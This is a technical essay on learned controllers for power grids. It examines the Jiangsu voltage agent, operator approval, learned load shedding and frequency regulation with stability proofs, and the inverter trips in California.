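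Shi and Wang also report good results on a 200-bus model of Illinois, including cases with a line out of service. But they claim fast, effective solutions only where reactive power is sufficient or unevenly distributed, and they left shortages for later work. Voltage is hardest to control during a shortage, when an operator may have no set-point left to raise.

### How the Jiangsu agent works

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent for the grid of the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 high-voltage lines, and 12 generators in five power plants. The control centre's computer saves a snapshot of the grid every five minutes. The agent reads voltages and power flows from the snapshot and produces a set-point for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. It has to keep voltages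 between 0.97 and 1.07, keep lines within their ratings, and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent.

In training, the agent proposes set-points for a saved snapshot of the grid, and the power-flow program that the operators use calculates what would happen. The agent can try again, up to a few dozen times, before moving to the next snapshot. Because each round covers only one moment, the agent doesn't learn to prepare for the evening peak. As in the basic French simulator, nothing enforces the N-1 rule.

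The published reward has four cases:

- If any voltage or line is outside its limits, the agent loses points in proportion to a measure of the excess.
- If everything is within limits and losses have fallen, it earns 50 points plus 10 for each per cent saved.
- If everything is within limits but losses have risen by 2 per cent or more, it loses 100 points.
- If everything is within limits and losses are unchanged or up by less than 2 per cent, it loses between one and two points.

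Taken literally, the formula sometimes penalizes the agent more for fixing a voltage violation than for leaving it. The penalty for a slight violation at one bus is less than one point, whether engineers enter the voltage in kilovolts or as a fraction. If fixing it raises losses slightly, the penalty is larger, and for a 2 per cent rise it is 100 points, even though an operator would want the violation fixed. This conflict would arise when the grid has few good options, but it would rarely show up in the averages, because on most snapshots the agent could fix the violation and reduce losses together.

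The reward for low losses also favours running the grid near the top of its voltage band. At a higher voltage, a line needs less current to carry the same power, and losses grow with the square of the current, so raising the voltage by 1 per cent cuts losses by about 2 per cent. But running near the top of the band leaves less room for a sudden rise in voltage, for instance when a large customer disconnects.

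### What the developers reported

From 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020, Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots, about 60 per cent of the five-minute intervals in that period. The agent produced a valid action in 99.41 per cent of cases, all but about 43. Of the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, it eliminated the violation in 1,014 and reduced it in the other five. On average it cut losses by 3.64 per cent.

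These results come from the developers and the utility. All nine authors worked for GEIRI North America or Jiangsu Electric Power, which paid for the work, and they cite no outside evaluation. They describe their evidence as "numerical simulations", which suggests that the power-flow program calculated the savings and nobody measured them on the live grid.

The test was not very demanding either. Diao and colleagues made two extra copies of each snapshot, shuffled the data and set aside a fifth for testing. If they shuffled the copies together with the originals, as their description suggests, about 96 per cent of the test snapshots had an identical copy in the training data. Snapshots taken five minutes apart are also much alike, so the test data would have resembled the training data even without the copies. They also compared losses after the agent acted with losses before it acted, rather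 than with the losses a conventional optimisation program would have achieved.

Members of the same team published a more revealing comparison in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They took 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from January to March 2020 that contained violations, and counted how many attempts different methods needed to fix the violations in simulation. One method chose set-points at random, and another was a network trained to imitate the random choices that had worked.

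| Method | Unsolved among 1,000 test cases | Average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random set-points | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness kept | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, always the preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random choices | 21 | 1 |

Choosing settings at random solved the most cases. Trying random settings on real generators would be a terrible way to operate them, but a control room could test a dozen in its power-flow program and apply only the one that worked, all within seconds. The learned agents save those seconds but leave slightly more cases unsolved, and the time saved matters little when snapshots are five minutes apart.

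The imitation result also shows how simple the task was. Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning agent learned mainly from its last, successful attempt in each round, so they trained a network on the successful attempts alone. That network performed slightly better than the agent after much less training. A single correct action usually completed the task, so reinforcement learning's ability to plan ahead was of little use.

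Zhou and colleagues split the snapshots into training and test sets at random to remove the effect of the season. Splitting them by date would have been more informative, particularly as the pandemic disrupted demand in those months. PJM, the grid operator that coordinated AEP in 2003, had a similar disruption, with weekday peak demand in its area falling by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) use this figure to explain how a model's performance can decline when conditions no longer resemble its training data. They add that the decline may be gradual, so staff can find it hard to decide when to return to the old system.

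The Jiangsu team tried to prevent such a decline by running three training processes at once, updating them twice a week and using the best model. This keeps the agent current, but a dispatcher who has learned what to expect from it may be working with a different model a few days later. If the agent acts on the grid, it also retrains on snapshots affected by its own settings.

Diao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were extending the method to larger parts of the province with similar performance, but they gave no figures. Other researchers in China have tested a related agent for line flows, but they used planning cases from neighbouring Zhejiang, which are further from live operation. Evidence of a working deployment would have to include voltages measured before and after the agent acted, preferably over several years, and an comparison by someone outside State Grid with the utility's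 previous method.

### Whether the agent acted alone

The developers' descriptions differ on the operator's role. Duan calls the agent "closed-loop" in *Grid Mind* but also writes that it supports operators in taking action. In Shi and Wang's diagram, the agent suggests an action and its expected result, and a supervisor verifies the action before anyone applies it. They planned to use Grid Mind as an assistant to operators in the medium term and as the core of a robot that operates the grid in the long term.

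The Jiangsu agent most likely advised operators, or only calculated what it would have done. Diao and colleagues write that it adjusts set-points every five minutes, which could mean that it acted alone, but they also list coordination with human operators among their difficulties. They describe closed-loop control as a separate pilot, then under way, in which an agent would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They are unlikely to have presented that as the next step if the first prototype had already controlled the generators.

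The small zone was a sensible choice for a first closed-loop trial because a wrong action there affects few customers. But switching a capacitor changes the voltage in a single step, whereas an operator can move a set-point gradually. An agent that switches too often could also wear out the equipment, since every operation uses up part of a breaker's life.

### Whether approval is a safeguard or a formality

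Suppose that the Jiangsu agent makes a recommendation every five minutes and a dispatcher approves each one, for a total of 288 approvals a day. At the published rate of 99.41 per cent, about one recommendation in 170 would be invalid, or one every 14 hours. A dispatcher with other work would soon approve them all without checking.

The approval would also add little to the automatic check. The power-flow program can reject recommendations that fail its check before the dispatcher sees them. The dispatcher is useful only for catching errors that are also in the program's model, such as a line listed as in service when it isn't. That takes information from elsewhere, perhaps a telephone call from a repair crew. FirstEnergy's operators received such calls in 2003 and discounted them, so even an independent source doesn't guarantee a useful check.

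One proposed remedy is to supply explanations with the software's recommendations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes several techniques for this. One estimates how much each measurement contributed to a recommendation, and another finds a change in the measurements that would have led to a different recommendation. These could help an engineer find a fault in the agent. They are less useful to a dispatcher who has a few minutes to judge whether an action is safe, because they show only why the agent recommended it. A power-flow calculation tests safety more directly.

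Approval works better for rare, serious decisions. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM directed AEP to disconnect customers before further failures could start a cascade. PJM's usual tools deal with one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but this time 16 transmission lines or other elements were out of service and PJM had to guard against ten further failures. PJM staff later developed a method that calculates how much load to cut and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. Walter and colleagues report that the method passed its tests, but that in internal discussions PJM favoured having an operator verify any plan before sending it to a utility.

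In that situation, requiring the operator's approval preserves slack. The lines have not failed yet, so the operator has some minutes to decide, and is unlikely to approve a proposal to cut off thousands of customers without reading it. The operator might instead hesitate too long. Regular exercises with the software, including some in which it is wrong, could reduce that risk.

For routine voltage control, a utility could have people approve the limits instead of each action. Engineers would decide beforehand how far the agent may move a set-point and which measurements it must check, and staff would handle the rest. Zhou and colleagues found a fairly clear boundary in their data between the cases that changing set-points could fix and the few that it couldn't, so a program might recognise many of the hard cases and alert staff early. However, dispatchers would lose practice because they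 would see only the hardest voltage problems.

### Learned load shedding

Some emergencies leave no time for approval. After a short circuit on a hot day, the motors in air conditioners may stall. A stalled motor draws several times its normal current, much of it reactive, and keeps the voltage low even after relays have cleared the fault. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover, but it has to happen within seconds. Many utilities already do this automatically with undervoltage relays, each of which monitors one location and disconnects a preset amount of load.

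HADREC, a research project led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a federal laboratory in Washington State, trained agents in simulation to make this decision instead. Each agent reads voltages at several places and decides several times a second where to disconnect load and how much. It loses reward for low voltage and for every customer load it cuts. A fixed relay cuts the same amount regardless of how much is needed, so a good agent could save the grid with less disruption to customers.

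The training problem is harder than in Jiangsu because each cut changes what happens next. PNNL's *Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control* describes the general difficulty as controlling a system that can be only partly observed, over many steps and with a huge number of possible states and actions. An agent that has seen only simulated motors may misjudge how real ones recover. After a wrong decision, utilities may need a long time to reconnect everyone.

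Researchers at PSERC, an American university consortium for power-system research, trained a controller to restore voltage without shedding load. It adjusts the magnetising current of generators, which determines how much reactive power they supply. In simulations on a nine-bus grid and an artificial 2,000-bus model of Texas, voltage recovered quickly and smoothly with the controller and declined slowly without it. If such a controller makes a mistake, operators may still be able to shed load.

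HADREC's agents don't give operators less time to respond, because the undervoltage relays they would replace also act automatically. But the agents do change how a mistake could spread. Each relay measures its own location, so a faulty sensor affects only one relay. A single agent that uses measurements from many places can make better decisions, but it depends on communication links, and bad data could make it cut load across a whole region. Utilities could keep the relays as a backup, set to act slightly later than the agent. The relays would then still protect the grid if the agent did nothing, though they couldn't reverse an unnecessary cut.

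The table compares the voltage agent with operators who choose set-points using ordinary control-room software, and learned load shedding with fixed undervoltage relays.

| Question | Voltage agent, advisory | Voltage agent, closed loop | Learned load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Partly: one grid model can mislead the agent and the staff | Yes: one program moves all five plants | Yes, if one agent replaces many separate relays |
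| New feedback loop? | Partly, if operators follow the advice and the agent retrains on the results | Yes: it retrains on data that its own actions shaped | No, unless it retrains in service |
| Interacting controls? | Little: operators already adjusted the set-points | Partly: staff and other equipment act on the same voltages | Yes: generator regulators and any remaining relays respond too |
| Indirect information? | Partly: staff see a predicted result | Partly, for the same reason | Little: nobody could follow events this fast before |
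| Behaviour nobody understands? | Partly: a power-flow program can test each action | Partly, if that test stays in place | Yes: there is little time to test an action |
| Less time to intervene? | No | Yes: minutes at each decision | No: the relays already act alone |
| Lost fallback? | Little, if staff keep choosing some settings themselves | Partly: staff lose practice, and lower losses may use up voltage margin | Only if utilities remove the relays |

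### What control rooms and rules permit

The large American grid operators use machine learning mostly for forecasts and warnings. ERCOT says it currently uses one tool to forecast the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and another to flag unusual market prices. Neither tool controls equipment. ERCOT sees a wider role for machine learning in real-time decisions, mainly in software that makes recommendations to operators.

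PJM's experience suggests that staffing and maintenance can stop such a project before safety becomes an issue. Volunteers built a model that forecast some of the power exchanged with neighbouring grids very well, but PJM abandoned it because nobody had the job of maintaining it. Another program detected unusual demand as a storm crossed the region, but PJM dropped it because operators couldn't tell from the results what to do. A third searched utilities' outage notices for new equipment about to enter service. Each company's notices had to be prepared differently, and PJM left the task to people. A controller that retrains twice a week, like the one in Jiangsu, would need more attention than any of these.

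Operators' workload is a further constraint. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in control rooms. The group's report lists data overload and mental strain among the problems that machine learning might ease. Advisory software can also add to the strain if it gives operators another screen to watch.

PNNL and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools at the laboratory's operations centre, where researchers can try difficult scenarios without risk to customers. AZoM quotes Todd Hay, a PNNL researcher, as saying that people can't match the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Hay wants tools that sort the information so that a person can make an informed decision. That makes sense for planning a power shutoff during a wildfire, but it cannot work for changes within milliseconds,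 which are over before a person can read anything. Either automatic equipment handles such changes or operators keep enough reserve to absorb them.

New York's regulators audited utilities' use of AI and warned that growing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but being able to reconstruct these things is a practical requirement for closed-loop control. The investigators of the 2003 blackout could work out what FirstEnergy's alarm program had done, and when. For a learned controller, they would also need the exact version of the neural network and the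 measurements it received at each step.

Official guidance in the United States is mostly voluntary. NERC's November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations is not enforceable, unlike the standards that followed the 2003 blackout. In December 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, with Australian and other partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends human oversight and a safe way to continue operating when the AI fails. The Jiangsu design partly meets the second recommendation because its voltage regulators hold their last set-points.

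The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or gas. Such a system must record events automatically and allow a person to oversee it, and the law includes a specific warning about people's tendency to rely too much on automatic output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, under an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Which systems the duties cover will depend largely on how regulators interpret "safety component". An agent that disconnects customers to prevent a collapse probably qualifies. The Jiangsu agent is harder to classify, since a utility could describe it as a program for saving energy even though it also controls the voltage of a whole city.

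## Learned frequency regulation

The Jiangsu voltage agent had five minutes between decisions. A program that regulates frequency has only seconds to act after a power station fails, so no dispatcher can approve its actions. Some researchers rely on mathematical proof instead. They restrict what a neural network can learn so that any control rule it learns keeps the grid stable, at least in a simplified model.

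### How fast the frequency falls

When a power station fails, the inertia of the remaining generators limits how fast the frequency falls. Engineers measure this inertia by the constant H, the number of seconds a machine could supply its full rated power from its rotational energy alone. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2 to 7 seconds for typical power stations. Machines with inertia constant H and combined rating S store H × S of rotational energy.

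The stored energy varies with the square of the speed, so slowing the machines by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of it. This is where the 2 comes from in the swing equation for a whole grid:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × lost power / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the nominal frequency. Take a 50-hertz grid with S = 50 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) and H = 4 seconds. If it loses 1 gigawatt, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.125 hertz per second. If solar plants and batteries displace so many spinning machines that H drops to 2 seconds, the rate doubles to 0.25 hertz per second.

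The deadline comes from relays that automatically disconnect customers when the frequency gets too low. If the relays started at 49 hertz and nothing else responded first, the example grid would reach that point in eight seconds with H = 4 and four seconds with H = 2.

North American grids have narrower margins. Load shedding starts at 59.5 hertz in most of the United States and at 59.3 in Texas. Denholm and colleagues work through the loss of one of 30 identical 1,000-megawatt generators, each with H = 4. Without governor response, the frequency would fall at 0.26 hertz per second and reach 59.5 hertz in about two seconds. Motors slow down as the frequency falls and draw less power, which delays this by about 0.4 seconds. The governors begin to raise output after half a second and stop the fall after about three seconds, just above 59.6 hertz.

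Governors cannot act much faster because they have to move valves, and the extra steam or water takes time to arrive. Denholm and colleagues report that governors typically respond at 0.3 to 2 per cent of a machine's rating per second. ERCOT (2018) warns that if the frequency falls fast enough, it may reach the load-shedding threshold before governors take effect. Texas therefore pays some large customers to let their equipment disconnect automatically half a second after the frequency drops below 59.7 hertz. Batteries and other inverter-connected equipment can also respond far faster than a governor, which reduces the inertia a grid needs.

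### Droop and secondary control

Governors and many inverters follow a rule called droop control, in which output changes in proportion to the frequency error:

extra output = k × (f₀ − f).

With the common governor setting, a fall of 0.05 hertz (0.1 per cent) on the 50 GVA grid raises output by 1 gigawatt (2 per cent). So if every machine takes part and has spare capacity, the frequency settles at 49.95 hertz after the loss of 1 gigawatt. Droop alone cannot return it to 50 hertz, because the rule gives no extra output at that frequency. A larger k reduces the remaining error but makes the equipment work harder, and a strong response that arrives late can cause oscillations.

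Secondary control, which removes the remaining error, also has to work out which area should make up the loss, since the frequency falls everywhere. Each balancing authority calculates its area control error:

(actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (f − f₀),

where β is the amount by which the area's output responds to frequency. Suppose the example grid consists of area A, with 20 GVA and β = 8 gigawatts per hertz, and area B, with 30 GVA and β = 12. A power station in A fails. At 49.95 hertz, droop has added 0.4 gigawatts in A and 0.6 in B, and B's share flows to A. B's error is 0.6 − 12 × 0.05 = 0, so its computer does nothing. A's error is −0.6 − 8 × 0.05 = −1, exactly the missing gigawatt.

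A's computer then sends its generators a correction based on the present error and the sum of past errors. The sum keeps growing until the error is zero, so this method can restore 50 hertz when droop cannot. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) tests a learned version of this task with a new command every two seconds, an interval taken from PJM's manual.

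In primary control, a learned controller replaces the straight-line relationship between frequency and power with a curve. Inverters can follow almost any curve because they have no valves to move. In secondary control, a learned controller replaces the formula that turns the area control error into commands. The generators, batteries and protective relays stay the same in both cases.

### A learned curve with a proof of stability

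In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) train a separate neural network for the inverter-connected equipment, such as a battery, at each point on the grid. Each network sets the equipment's power using only the frequency at its own location. Training minimises a combination of the largest frequency deviation and the average square of the power adjustment.

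The networks must keep the battery idle at the nominal frequency, and the power the battery takes from the grid must never decrease as the frequency rises. This means that the further the frequency falls below nominal, the more power the battery supplies, up to its limit.

Cui and colleagues prove that this is enough for stability by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that measures how far the grid is from settling. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. For the grid, the function combines the generators' speed deviations, which act like the ball's motion, with the angles between generators, which act like its height. Each battery's main contribution to the function's rate of change is

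−(ω − ω\*) × (u(ω) − u(ω\*)),

where ω is the local frequency deviation, ω\* is the deviation at which the grid will settle, and u is the power the battery takes. If u never decreases as ω rises, the two brackets cannot have opposite signs. The battery can then only remove energy from the disturbance, like friction.

A curve that always rises makes the battery supply more power the further the frequency falls below nominal. Without this constraint, a battery could supply power whenever the frequency is low and still make a drop worse. Suppose it supplies 10 megawatts at 0.10 hertz below nominal but only 6 megawatts at 0.15 hertz below. If the grid has settled at the first point and the frequency falls towards the second, the battery withdraws 4 megawatts of support and the frequency falls further.

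The restriction is built into the network. The network has 20 artificial neurons, and its output is a line made of straight segments. Its adjustable numbers are set up so that no segment can slope downwards. Training changes where the segments meet and how steep they are. Cui and colleagues prove that, with enough segments, such a network can come as close as desired to any smooth curve that meets their conditions.

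The proof also holds for grids whose inertia and line layout differ from those of the grid used in training, as long as the grid has a steady state. If a utility closes a power station, the curve may no longer be optimal, but it still meets the condition for stability. This partly answers the concern that a learned controller becomes outdated as the grid changes.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee applies to a simplified grid:

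- Voltage is constant everywhere, and lines lose no power.
- Each generator follows the swing equation, without the details of its turbine and magnetic field.
- Batteries measure frequency exactly and respond at once.
- The angles between connected points on the grid stay below 90 degrees.

Delay is probably the most important omission. Generators can swing against each other about once a second. A battery that responds to such a swing half a second late pushes with it, adding energy instead of removing it. The curve still rises everywhere, but the proof no longer applies. Droop control has the same weakness, which engineers manage by limiting k. A learned curve needs a similar limit on the slope of its steepest segment.

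The published theorem also goes slightly too far in guaranteeing that the grid will settle from any starting point where the angles are below 90 degrees, whatever the generators' speeds. The proof shows only that the energy falls while the angles stay in that range, and a generator that starts there with enough speed can swing out of it. The guarantee is therefore reliable only for disturbances too small to cause this.

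A guarantee of stability does not prevent load shedding, because the frequency could dip to 59.4 hertz and cause relays to disconnect customers before it settles as the theorem predicts. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) treats keeping the frequency within limits as a separate problem, since neither primary nor secondary control guarantees this by itself during a disturbance. It proposes a filter at each inverter that uses only local measurements.

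### The gain over droop

Cui and colleagues tested their controllers on a simulated New England grid with 10 generators and 39 buses. The simulation used a more detailed generator model than the proof did and included the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency, so it tested some of the proof's simplifications.

They also trained a network without the restriction. Its training loss settled normally, but the network caused large oscillations when they ran it on the simulated grid. They explain that training can check only a limited number of cases. Each training run also lasted only two seconds, which is too short to reveal an oscillation that grows slowly. An engineer who looked only at the training results would have had little reason to reject the network.

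The restricted network's average cost was about 11 per cent lower than that of a droop controller with the best linear response for each location. But the largest frequency deviation after a sudden increase in load was about the same with both controllers, although the network adjusted power much less. The smaller adjustments might reduce battery wear or leave the battery's owner more energy for other uses, but the grid operator's margin above load shedding would hardly change.

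The gain also depends on how the cost formula weighs frequency deviation against control effort. In that test, an operator who cared only about the frequency dip would have had little reason to replace droop control.

Cui and colleagues also compared two ways of training the restricted network. Their own method, which sends corrections back through the equations of the simulated grid, took 18 minutes. A standard reinforcement learning method took 70 minutes and produced a controller whose cost function value was about 6 per cent higher. The faster method needs equations for the grid, so its training relies on a model even though the stability condition does not.

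### Secondary control and recent methods

Secondary control is harder to restrict in this way because the controller has to coordinate many generators and account for past errors, which a single curve can't describe. In 2018, Yan and Xu published a method that trains a network for this task with deep reinforcement learning. The network can output any value in a continuous range. They later extended the method to several areas whose controllers cooperate. *Model-Free Load Frequency Control of Nonlinear Power Systems* (2024) cites both papers and also presents a method that trains without equations for the grid.

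Methods of this kind can adapt to generators that are difficult to model, but they lack a built-in stability guarantee like Cui and colleagues'. Developers typically add a large penalty for frequencies outside a set range, which discourages instability in the simulated cases but doesn't rule it out in others. Yan and Xu's controllers may well be stable in practice, but the failure of Cui and colleagues' unrestricted network shows why good training results are not enough to establish stability.

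Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) leave most of the secondary controller unlearned in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* so that they can guarantee its behavior. Conventional equations calculate how to restore the frequency and divide the work among generators at the lowest cost. A neural network only reshapes the final output, using a curve that must rise and pass through zero. Yu and colleagues prove that the frequency returns to its nominal value from any starting point and that the final division of work is the cheapest. Learning affects only how the frequency recovers, including how far it dips and how much effort the recovery takes.

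This stronger guarantee relies on a simpler grid model, in which the power on a line is proportional to the angle across it. The controllers also have to exchange values with their neighbours, and the proof doesn't cover a failed communication link. They need estimates of each generator's inertia and damping as well. In simulations on a 39-bus grid, the learned version handled the recovery better than the alternatives.

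*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation instead of trial and error. The microgrid, a small local grid, has diesel generators and wind turbines. A turbine can briefly support the frequency by giving up some of its rotor's energy. For each of many simulated disturbances, a solver is given the disturbance's size and calculates the smallest control effort that keeps the frequency within limits. A neural network then learns to produce the same actions without being given the size. The training must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition.

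Kamal and colleagues prove stability only for a reduced model with four variables, and their condition uses that model's particular numbers. Unlike Cui and colleagues, they may have to repeat the check if the microgrid changes. The proof does not cover the frequency limits. The network learns these from the solver's examples, which it may not copy perfectly. Kamal and colleagues write in their abstract that the controllers always keep the frequency within preset bounds, but later describe the simulated deviations as "close to predefined safety limits".

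Other recent controllers give up local control. The one in *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) calculates commands for all its inverters from measurements at every inverter, and the method doesn't account for noise in those measurements. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient*, all the generators use one trained network, which receives data on the whole grid as well as on each machine. Using data from across the grid could improve coordination, but one bad data feed could then affect every generator.

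### Whether any has run on a real grid

No learned frequency regulator appears to have run on a public grid, although a company could have tried one without publishing the results. The controllers of Cui, Yu and Kamal and their colleagues have been tested only in simulation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes most research on reinforcement learning with safety constraints as still theoretical. The working installations it reports include software for tuning four gas turbines, cooling data centres and controlling combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power stations, but none of these tasks is frequency regulation.

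Batteries can regulate frequency with fixed rules instead of learned ones. *Successful test of grid frequency stabilization with German battery storage* (ESS News, 2026) reports that the German network company Westnetz, after earlier simulations and laboratory tests, is testing a battery that compensates for short-term fluctuations on a working grid. This is evidence that batteries and inverters can regulate frequency, but there is no indication that the battery follows a learned rule.

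Machine learning may also be used to bid in the market for frequency reserves. Aaltonen and colleagues (2021) train an agent to decide how much battery capacity to offer to Finland's primary frequency reserve in *A Simulation Environment for Training a Reinforcement Learning Agent Trading a Battery Storage*. The agent handles the bids, but the battery must still respond to frequency as the market's technical rules require. A poor bid can cost the owner money or leave the battery short of charge, but it doesn't change how the battery is required to respond when frequency falls.

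A third task, between bidding and regulation, is dividing the work among batteries. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to do this while avoiding deep discharges, which wear batteries out. Such an agent is meant to make batteries last longer, but it could affect reliability if it left too many of them empty at once.

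### How much the learning adds

Like any replacement for a governor, a learned curve takes away almost none of the time people have to make decisions, because with droop engineers already make their judgements beforehand, when they choose the settings. They can do the same with Cui and colleagues' controller, and can draw its whole rule as a graph with one input and one output. This makes it much easier to predict than the Jiangsu network, which turns measurements from a whole city into several set-points.

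But a readable rule for each battery doesn't make their combined behaviour predictable. The zone 3 relays in 2003 had readable rules too, but nobody had worked out how they would interact. Cui and colleagues' proof does cover the interaction among batteries and generators, but only while its assumptions about voltage and other conditions hold. A major disturbance is likely to break several of these at once.

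Coupling could also tighten if fast batteries work well for years and operators respond by running the grid with fewer spinning generators. On the 50 GVA grid, halving H would leave four seconds instead of eight if the batteries then failed to respond. This is a serious loss of slack, but operators would have the same incentive to cut generators if the batteries used ordinary droop. Learned control adds to the risk only to the extent that operators cut reserves further because of it, and its small improvement over droop gives them little reason to do so.

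The argument about speed is weaker for secondary control, where dispatchers have time to step in. But an unrestricted neural network that sent poor commands could use up reserves before staff understood why. Su and colleagues consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for a grid's core dispatch because it may occasionally break limits, yet they list frequency control among its suitable uses. Without a proof or an independent check, their objection applies to frequency control too.

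The table compares Cui and colleagues' learned curve with droop, and an unrestricted secondary controller with conventional automatic generation control.

| Question | Restricted primary controller | Unrestricted secondary controller |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Little: each network uses its own measurement, though all come from one training program | Little new: one computer already commands the area's generators |
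| New feedback loop? | No: it replaces the droop loop | No, unless it retrains in service |
| Interacting controls? | Little new: droop controllers also act on the shared frequency | Partly: an unusual command may work against droop or a neighbouring area |
| Indirect information? | No | Partly, if it relies on estimates of demand or conditions elsewhere |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Little for one battery, partly for the whole grid outside the proof's assumptions | Yes |
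| Less time to intervene? | No | Little: the old program also acts alone, but staff may take longer to recognise a fault |
| Lost fallback? | Only if operators reduce inertia or reserves | Partly, if the utility removes the old program |

A utility could introduce the restricted controller gradually, because a droop line is already a curve that rises through zero. The proof allows any mixture of lines and curves, so engineers could start with the existing droop setting on every battery, bend the line slightly on a few, and return to the straight line if they saw oscillations. They would learn a lot about delay and wear from a short trial but little about the loss of a large power station, so they would still have to test that case in a detailed simulation with realistic delays and changing voltage.

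## Identical inverter settings in California and Iberia

If a utility put the same learned curve on every battery, any flaw in the curve would affect all of them at once. Nobody appears to have done this on a public grid, but many thousands of grid inverters already follow identical rules written by engineers. In California in 2016 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, large numbers of such devices reacted together to a disturbance and made it worse. Learned controllers played no known part in these events, but the events are the closest field evidence of what widely copied controllers could do, because a trained program is as easy to copy as a setting.

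Suppose a grid has 100 solar plants, and each has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down wrongly during a short circuit. If the plants fail independently, the chance of losing ten or more at once is less than one in ten million. If they share a flaw that makes them all shut down together, the chance of losing all 100 is 1 per cent. The average loss is one plant in both cases, but operators hold reserves for the loss of their largest single unit, not for the loss of every solar plant at once.

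### The Blue Cut fire and the Virginia data centres

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in the Cajon Pass in southern California. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) counts 15 short circuits on the lines that day. Protective equipment cleared all of them normally, yet in four cases solar plants stopped producing. The largest loss of solar output, 1,178 megawatts, came at 11:45 with a short circuit that lasted about 42 milliseconds. The plants' own inverters had stopped supplying power, although the short circuit had not cut off any of the plants.

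An inverter has to keep its current in step with the grid's voltage wave. It tracks the wave's position in its cycle, called the phase, and calculates the frequency from how quickly the phase advances. A short circuit can shift the phase abruptly. In a simple version of the calculation, the result is

60 + jump / (360 × T) hertz,

where the jump is in degrees and T is the measuring time in seconds. A backward jump of 18 degrees, measured over one cycle (a sixtieth of a second), gives 57 hertz. Measured over half a second, the same jump gives 59.9 hertz. The true frequency of the western network never fell below 59.867 hertz during the event.

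About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters that calculated a false low frequency. Their settings made them shut down within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below, which left no time for the reading to recover. Roughly 450 megawatts more came from inverters that stop supplying current whenever the voltage is below 90 per cent of normal. These returned to full output over about two minutes. About 100 megawatts more came from inverters that shut down on a separate protection against excess current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

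Manufacturers knew about the 57-hertz setting. NERC's own standard, in force for only eleven weeks, listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency for the western network. The standard allowed a plant to disconnect at that point, but many manufacturers believed it required disconnection. Apparently neither they nor the grid operators had foreseen how inverters with that setting would respond to a distorted wave. Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they identified eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four during the fire.

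Manufacturers found the cause by replaying recordings of the short circuit into their inverters. One model calculated a frequency close to 57 hertz. Its manufacturer agreed to add a five-second delay before the inverter disconnects, more than a hundred times as long as the short circuit had lasted.

The voltage setting was harder to correct. In simulations with high solar output, a single short circuit could push the voltage below 90 per cent at inverters producing about 7,200 megawatts, six times the loss during the fire. NERC therefore recommended that inverters return to full output within five seconds. Making them supply current throughout the dip would have taken more work. At least one manufacturer said 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or possibly replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

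Similar losses have continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers losses during another Californian fire, in October 2017. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, which monitors reliability on the western network, describes four disturbances in 2024, including one in which the network lost 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. These events show that correcting one setting left other shared weaknesses in place, but not that the five-second delay failed, because inverters can shut down for several reasons.

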